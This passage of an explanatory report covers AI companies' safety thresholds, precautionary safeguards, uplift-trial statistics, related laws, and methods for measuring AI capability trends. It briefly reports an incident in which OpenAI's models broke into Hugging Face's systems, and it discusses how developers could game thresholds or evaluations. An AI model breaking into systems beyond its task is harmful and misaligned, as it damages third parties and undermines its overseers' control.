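| AI research | Ability or rate: replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Ability or rate: act as a skilled assistant to every researcher (High), or automate research fully (Critical) | Ability or rate: automate a research team, or substantially speed up AI progress |

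*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the three companies' wording in July 2026. For cyber it quotes version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.4 took effect that month, and Anthropic still listed 3.4 as current on 2 December. The OpenAI wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The DeepMind wording is from version 3, published in September 2025.

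Of these, only a rate threshold is directly about a capability jump. A model can cross an ability threshold through steady improvement, like Model 5 in the top row of the first table. It can cross an expected-harm threshold without improving at all, if the company gives more people access or someone steals it. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyber but not DeepMind's threshold, because DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow and OpenAI's depends only on what the model can do. Two companies could therefore correctly report opposite results for equally capable models.

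Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the most exact of the rate thresholds. The company worries that AI could speed up AI research and so bring all the other dangers sooner. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the price. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the usual rate and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. The usual rate is the fastest pace over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research, or the pace Anthropic would expect without that help, whichever is higher.

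Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Progress compounds, so if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies them by 81 rather than 18.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addressed the case where AI tools make researchers far more productive but other things slow down, perhaps because chips are scarce, and the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic wouldn't count that as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown might go on cancelling the gain. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because the wording includes "expect", the threshold can be met before the faster pace appears in any data. In November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on expected rather than observed progress, as Zinner reports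 in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

OpenAI's Critical level for AI research includes a rate too, a sustained pace about five times that of 2024.

DeepMind adds an early warning threshold below each of its main ones. Its evaluators set this "alert" low enough that a model should reach it some months before a successor could become dangerous. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert, but DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the main threshold. A mistaken alert need not embarrass anyone, because it only commits the company to look more closely and make a plan. Outsiders can also use the date of an alert to check it later. If no model has reached the main threshold after two years, the alert was probably set too low.

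### What happens after a crossing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that reduce the risk enough before the company deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. DeepMind reviews the case for safety before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds. For its AI research thresholds, it also applies this review to large-scale internal use.

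Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised more than the current version does. It publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, explains that from the start this commitment had meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

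For known biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections, including both software that blocks dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways around it. Crossing the AI research threshold triggers work on stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, and published risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic promises to delay a model this capable only in certain circumstances, chiefly if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that their own models are safe, but it may choose to pause at other times.

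Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. That describes the problem fairly, but crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less. The change may make its warnings easier to interpret. A company that must stop work when a model crosses a threshold has a strong motive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. If the consequence is milder, the company has less to lose by admitting that it has.

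### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy described dangerous cyber abilities, such as finding new chains of software flaws or running large intrusions that are hard to detect, but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the category, and the version in force in December still does not include it. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests for these abilities but has not committed to letting any result trigger safeguards.

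Anthropic had only promised to consider a threshold, and it removed that promise. It also states that its policy doesn't cover every risk it takes seriously. But the timing was poor, because OpenAI deployed its first model treated as High for cyber in the same month, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). When Anthropic announces that a model is unusually good at hacking, outsiders have no threshold set in advance to compare it with, and have to judge the announcement on its own evidence.

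### Acting because nobody can rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that the model had crossed it. OpenAI did much the same in August with GPT-5. It treated the reasoning version as High for biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

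This is precautionary triggering. It happens because Anthropic had, since October 2024, put the burden of proof on showing that a model was far enough from each threshold. That becomes harder to show as models improve, even if none of them is dangerous. In February 2026 the company wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was getting harder and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like.

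The companies have a good case for acting this way. A trial with human participants can take months, and people may already be misusing the model by the time the results arrive. The protections on Opus 4 were aimed at a narrow set of topics, so most users would never notice a false alarm. Anthropic also argued that turning the protections on early would simplify later releases and let it improve them with experience. That seems right, since it is better to find a filter's flaws before the filter is needed. Missing a real danger does far more harm than adding a needless filter, so the cut-off for turning on protections should be very low.

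### A worked example: the biology uplift trials

In a biology uplift trial, the uplift is the average score of people who had the model's help divided by the average score of people who did not. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, where the threshold was 2. It judged the uplift from the next model, Opus 4.6, to be lower. The samples were small, and Anthropic published no confidence intervals for the ratios.

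The first two numbers are too imprecise to show that a model came close to the threshold but stayed below it. If each group had ten people, and scores within a group had a standard deviation of 40% of the group's average, a measured uplift of 1.97 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.8. Telling 1.97 from 2 with the usual confidence would take about 5,400 people in each group. The lower judgement for Opus 4.6 also looks more like noise than a loss of ability. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network that Anterola and colleagues discuss, while Opus 4.5 completed 11. But attacking a network is a different skill, and extra safety training could have made Opus 4.6 less willing to help with biology.

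With the same invented groups of ten, a company could raise the alarm when the measured uplift is at least 2. Or it could raise the alarm when the upper end of the confidence interval is at least 2, which here happens when the measured uplift is at least about 1.4. The table gives the chance of an alarm under each rule.

| True uplift | Alarm at a measured 2 or more | Alarm unless the trial rules out 2 |
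|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no help at all) | Less than 1% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 97.5% |
| 2.5 | 89% | More than 99% |

The ordinary rule misses half of the models that are really at the line, while the precautionary rule misses almost none. But the precautionary rule also flags nearly two thirds of models whose true uplift is only 1.5, compared with one in twenty under the ordinary rule. As with any change of cut-off, it catches more models at the line only by accepting more false alarms.

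A bigger trial would help much more than a different rule. With 100 people in each group, the precautionary rule would still flag 97.5% of models at the threshold, but it would flag a model with a true uplift of 1.5 only about once in a thousand trials. A trial of this size would be expensive, but a company that expects to use the same safeguards for years could reasonably pay for one to find out whether it needs them.

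### An alarm that stays on

Both of Anthropic's measured results would set off the precautionary alarm in the example, and so would a result of 3 or 10. If the next model were several times as helpful to a weapon-maker as the last, the alarm would still be on, and someone who heard only about the alarm wouldn't know about the increase.

OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, so giving GPT-5 the same designation in August no longer marked a change. Anthropic plans to keep its protections for biology indefinitely. That is sensible as a safety measure, but as with the permanent orange alert at American airports, people can't tell from it when the danger has risen.

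More levels can help people notice changes in capability, even if no safeguard depends on them. OpenAI cut its framework from four levels to two in 2025, keeping only High and Critical. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the lower levels may have had no practical effect, since every new model would reach at least Medium, but argues that they helped people think about how capable different models were. A company could also publish the measured result next to the label, so that readers can see a change from 1.97 to 4 even when the label stays the same.

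### Astra: a precaution that was confirmed

Several OpenAI models had been at High for cyber capability since February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, the second level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and two days later it released the model with extra safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

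This worked much like the two-stage alarm from detection theory, with an early warning that had consequences and a stricter test a few weeks later. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data. For the second stage, the evaluators built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

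That is strong evidence of a large improvement, but it is less clear from what OpenAI published whether it meets the wording of the threshold. One route to Critical requires working attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and the examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may well have seen more, but readers can't check whether the attacks covered "many" systems. OpenAI also ran both stages itself, although it said it would work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on testing.

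OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a hold on a very large training run, and monitoring that added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. Some of this was a response to an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so not all of it was a precaution triggered by the threshold. OpenAI also warned users that the new safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. After a false alarm this disruptive, a company should want better evidence before taking such precautions again than it needs for a narrow filter on biology questions.

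There is no level above Critical. If later models all reach it too, this threshold will also stay triggered, and OpenAI will need another way to announce the next large change. The company may be moving away from using thresholds as triggers anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to document why training is safe before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trying things and being scored on the results. A requirement that applies to every run can't fail because someone set a threshold too high, but it doesn't show when one run is different from the last.

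### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

The companies have mostly written their thresholds without showing where the numbers or adjectives come from. Anterola and colleagues try to derive them. For each way of attacking, they multiply three things:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. In an invented example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year on small companies, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for an expected $200 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $450 million. The increase of $250 million is more than the original harm, although the attempts and the success rate each rose by only half.

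The same model does more harm if anyone can download it than if only a few vetted companies can use it, so the method also multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor, set at 1 for an ordinary public service. A company can then estimate how tightly it would have to restrict a model to keep the harm below some limit.

For cyber, Anterola and colleagues can at least start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of harm a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but most victims don't report. Under the paper's central assumptions, a model able to carry out a whole intrusion would need its exposure cut to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion a year. If the added harm scales with the starting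 estimate, the low end of the range would allow an exposure of about 7.5% and the high end only 0.75%.

These figures shouldn't be taken very seriously, because the attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors are illustrative assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. The calculation can still help two people who reach different conclusions about a release find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the model's ability, or how well the company can keep attackers out.

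The proposed cyber threshold is based on the simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps, and not on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model completes the whole attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero" within a fixed budget of computation. No model before 2026 had finished the attack. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, finished in 3 of 10 in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. A larger budget lets a model get further, so the budget has to be part of the threshold.

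Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't trigger the threshold. But with the interval they chose, a single success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so the rule amounts to "at least one success". That may be fine, because a model can hardly complete a 32-step attack by accident, but it makes the result depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50, so a developer that wanted to avoid the threshold would run fewer. The paper does ask developers to fix the number in advance, and that number ought to be large.

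Anterola and colleagues could not produce even a provisional threshold for biology, because the evidence was too thin. Cybercriminals attack all the time, so there are records of attempts and losses, but almost nobody has tried to cause a mass-casualty epidemic. Suppose someone makes one serious attempt every ten years, a successful attack would kill a million people, and the chance of success is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected toll is then between 10 and 1,000 deaths a year. A limit of 50 deaths a year lies inside that range, so the method can't settle whether the risk is acceptable even before AI's effect is included. The uplift trials don't fill the gap, because they measure how well people do a task in a study, not how often anyone would attempt an attack or how likely it would be to work.

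### How precise are the frameworks, and what does the law require?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition.

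The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the grades apply to what companies wrote down, not what they did. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. A more useful figure may be 54%, the score of an imaginary company that took the best existing practice on each criterion. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Changing a threshold makes capability jumps harder to identify, because a model can appear to cross it, or not to, when only the wording has changed. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so readers can check for this.

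The laws that now refer to these frameworks mostly let companies set their own thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but as Anterola and colleagues observe, there is no shared standard it can be penalized for missing. Companies therefore have an incentive to write vague thresholds, because violations of them are harder to catch.

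New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition of scale and also requires a published framework. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic used those figures again in a draft proposal for federal law, as the threshold for blocking a model. These thresholds include numbers, but they describe a disaster rather than a test result, so someone still has to judge whether a model could cause such a disaster.

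Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Those that sign must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level above any the company's model has reached. They must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far.

Both requirements bear on the problem of the alarm that stays on. A company that must always have a level that hasn't been reached can't let its top alarm stay on permanently, and a published forecast would let outsiders notice if a model arrived much earlier than predicted. Regulators see the forecasts before the public does, if the public sees them at all, so much of the benefit depends on what companies choose to release. Companies have also begun to separate their legal duties from their own policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a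 Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, and Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate documents. Readers may now need to check two places to find out whether a company has a threshold for some danger.

### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past each limit, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI would use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit.

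Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, models predict pieces of words.) Evaluators look only at the probability it gave to the word that actually came next:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave them 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

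Perplexity has advantages for noticing a change in pace. Evaluators can average it over millions of words, so the measurement has very little noise. In the simulations of AI progress described earlier, noise delayed detection more than anything else did. Perplexity also improves gradually, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to write harder questions every few months.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Companies first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming. The last objection is the most worrying because this second stage can make a model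 much more capable without making it better at predicting text. A company close to a perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to focus on reinforcement learning, and its models would keep getting more capable while their perplexity stayed the same.

Kaplan's first objection applies especially to dangerous capabilities. Improved supporting software made GPT-4 Turbo far better at hacking but would not have changed its perplexity. Gaming would be harder to prevent than with an ordinary exam, because a company might want its model to look worse. Companies would need to agree on the text, keep it out of everyone's training data and use a unit that doesn't depend on how each model divides up words.

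Perplexity could still be one measure among several, which is how OpenAI proposes to use it. It would be a useful check on whether the general pace had changed, but a steady reading would not show that hacking or biology skills were steady too. OpenAI has not set the exact limit, so nobody can yet say whether today's models would already exceed it.

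## Measuring whether AI progress has left its trend

Arguments about whether AI progress has sped up mostly rest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. People plot both measures against release dates and look for a change in slope. Both have wide margins of error, which grow as models approach the top of the available tests, so jumps are hardest to measure in the most capable models.

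### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may both score 50%, but on tests of very different difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets around this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, with a formula of this kind:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

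A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, but neither has taken the other's benchmark. A third model has taken both, scoring 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model's ability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the new model is 20 points ahead of the old one. The real calculation uses all the models and benchmarks at once to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

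The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes two points on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains. Mistakes in these fixed points carry over to every score. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, and reportedly gave the 130 to a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its numbers too high to compare directly with Epoch's, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

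A benchmark measures a model's ability most precisely when the model gets about half the questions right. With 500 questions and a slope of 0.1, chance alone gives the ability estimate a standard error of about 0.9 points when a model scores 50%, and about 3.2 points when it scores 98%. At 98%, the benchmark is close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish between models. Errors in the answer key make this worse. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score 98%, and a very good but imperfect model may score the same. Epoch can add harder benchmarks, but the newest models' scores may then depend on a few tests that few older models have taken.

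### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs the model six times on each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and fits a curve that can be written as

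chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1 and a time horizon of two hours, a model completes two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks. It completes 80% of half-hour tasks, so its "80% time horizon" is 30 minutes.

A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people, so two hours is not how long the model works alone. The success rate is an average across tasks, and it varies widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

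Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as driving and computer use, with less robust data. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, noted in a post for METR (2026) that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Kwa also warned against reading much into any one model's number. The error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and they widen as the tests saturate. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for the next version, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

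Opus 4.6 looked like a jump, and Cotra, who works at METR, raised her forecasts because of it. But if time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, a model released that soon after Opus 4.5 would have had a time horizon of about 6.2 hours, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. So this result alone couldn't rule out the old trend, although comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Cotra had better evidence from the longest tasks. Of the 19 estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

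The slope of the trend is much more certain than the level. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that an error as large as the typical difference between two people could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

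An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose a model's measured time horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If people could do the "eight-hour" tasks in four hours, there were only two doublings, or one every six months. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public data.

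### Epoch's test for an acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

More flexible curves usually fit past data better, even when they are only following noise, so the researchers used cross-validation, judging each curve by its forecasts. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its forecasts with the scores of later models. They then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, they chose forecasts up to six months ahead as their main test.

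Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts on those three came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, and another to the remaining models. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may not reward the skills that companies had been training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to detect a real change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these, where a computer can check the answer. The pace of progress may have differed on other tasks, such as writing a good policy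 memo.

Epoch's checks make the acceleration fairly convincing. Companies had begun to release models more often, which can look like faster progress on a chart, so the researchers also filled in the days between releases and got the same broad result. They were less sure of the curve's shape, because several accelerating curves remained plausible when they removed data points to test whether the best fit would change. They also chose the split between reasoning and other models in hindsight. Cross-validation doesn't correct for that, and someone forecasting in 2023 would have had no reason to fit a separate line to each group.

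### A step, a steeper line or a smooth curve

In another invented example, six models released at regular intervals score 100, 104, 108, 118, 124 and 131. The table compares three ways to interpret those scores, each fitted by least squares.

| Reading | Largest miss on the six scores | Forecast for the tenth model |
|---|---|---|
| One-off step after the third model, with the same pace before and after | 1.4 | 151 |
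| Steeper line after the third model, with no step | 1.6 | 162 |
| Smooth upward curve | 1.9 | 172 |

If scores can be off by two points either way, all three readings fit. They differ mainly in the scores they predict for later models. The seventh model might separate the step, which predicts 135, from the other two, which predict 139 and 140. Separating the steeper line from the smooth curve would probably take until the ninth. At the earlier pace of four points a model, even the tenth model would have scored only 136, so the evaluators can be confident of a change long before they can tell which reading is right.

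Knowing why a model landed above its trend can help predict how later models will perform. Todd considers several explanations. The result might be a fluke, in which case the next model should fall back to the trend line. The developer might have spent unusually heavily on computation for training, which brings later progress forward but is hard to repeat, so the change would look like a single step up. Or models might be learning general skills for long tasks, or speeding up their developers' research, in which case the following models should also be ahead of the trend. A company that had fallen behind might also be catching up, so its chart can show a jump that doesn't appear on the industry's chart.

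The choice of scale creates further doubt. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A rise from one hour to two and a rise from eight hours to 16 are equal steps on METR's logarithmic chart, but the second is eight times as large in hours. Changing the scale can therefore turn a smooth upward curve into a straight line. Sudden corners are harder to remove this way, because the new scale would need its own corner at exactly the same score. Evaluators therefore have more reason to trust abrupt breaks than gentle bends, though they still can't say that one break is twice as big as another.

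### METR's update of November 2026

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen since METR's first study, which put it at about seven months from 2019 onward. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and noted that no very large jumps had occurred. After METR added longer tasks early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

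*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, reports results on new and harder tasks. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. That is very fast, but it is about the same pace that the forum post had calculated months earlier. There is no sign yet of the slowdown that the post expected in 2026 or 2027, or of a second acceleration on this measure.

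The 27-hour figure is harder to compare with earlier numbers. In March Cotra guessed that models would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026 on tasks like those METR was then using. Perhaps she was too optimistic after Opus 4.6, or perhaps the new tasks give shorter time horizons than the old ones would have. The change of tasks could create or hide a bend in a chart that combines results from both sets.

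METR also tested work that requires judgement, and the results were weaker. Its staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is progress, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

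### Does real work follow the same trend?

The writer Ramez Naam thinks people have taken the time horizon charts far too seriously. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about how AI performs on their own staff's work. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the charts imply time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures do for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratio for OpenAI rises to 133 when he compares its figures, which imply an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes on real work there, with his estimate of 26.7 hours for the most capable models available on 1 September. The ratio of 33 seems fairer, since the larger one partly reflects differences between the models compared.

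OpenAI's own figures give a much longer time horizon at a lower success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. This suggests a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, more than ten times the 80% figure. Todd reports a similar spread in METR's tests of Opus 4.6, with 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. Comparing a 50% time horizon from one source with an 80% time horizon from another will therefore show a very large gap even if the models perform identically.

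Naam lists three objections from critics: that the ECI may be a poor measure for this purpose, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he used, and that some real tasks are impossible. The first matters because Naam's figures for the charts were converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR. The second is hard to check because Anthropic has published less detail and redacted much of the best evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

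Impossible tasks could shorten measured time horizons considerably, especially the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees assign can't be done whatever their length, perhaps because the model lacks access to a file. A model that would otherwise have a 50% time horizon of two hours and an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes would then have horizons of 84 minutes and seven and a half minutes. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% time horizon. That would explain part of Naam's gap, but the charts would still be a poor guide to useful work, because employers have to deal with the impossible tasks too.

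Independent evidence supports Naam's claim about the level of AI capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on the ECI. Similarly, METR's *Notes* reports that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

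Time horizons on real work could be shorter and still follow the same trend, however. If they were always 33 times shorter, they would double just as often and be about 18 months behind at the present pace. Only Naam's further claim, that the gap is growing, conflicts with the trend. He bases it partly on OpenAI's figures from June to October, a period in which time horizons would double only slightly more than once if they doubled every 3.6 months. Employees may also have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hold down the measured progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is still a valuable start, and a few more rounds with the same mix of tasks would show whether real work has its own, slower trend.

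### Apparent jumps with no jump in ability

Researchers have argued about false jumps since at least 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On some arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3's performance stayed near zero across several model sizes and then rose sharply.

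In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, most of the sudden improvement became gradual. Testing with more questions also showed that some scores that had looked like zero were slightly above it. A model that answers 0.5% of questions correctly has about a 61% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

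Wei answered that a nearly correct sum is still wrong, and that people often care about complete answers. Later work supported parts of both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tests, even when scored with partial credit, models performed no better than chance until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training smaller models on a task could help predict when larger ones would start to succeed at it. Evaluators can best deal with this by publishing both partial-credit scores, which show that an ability is approaching, and rates of complete success, which show when someone could use it.

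A better harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, can also produce a jump, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. METR chooses among several harnesses for each model. This is sensible for finding out what each model can do, but it means part of the trend may come from better harnesses.

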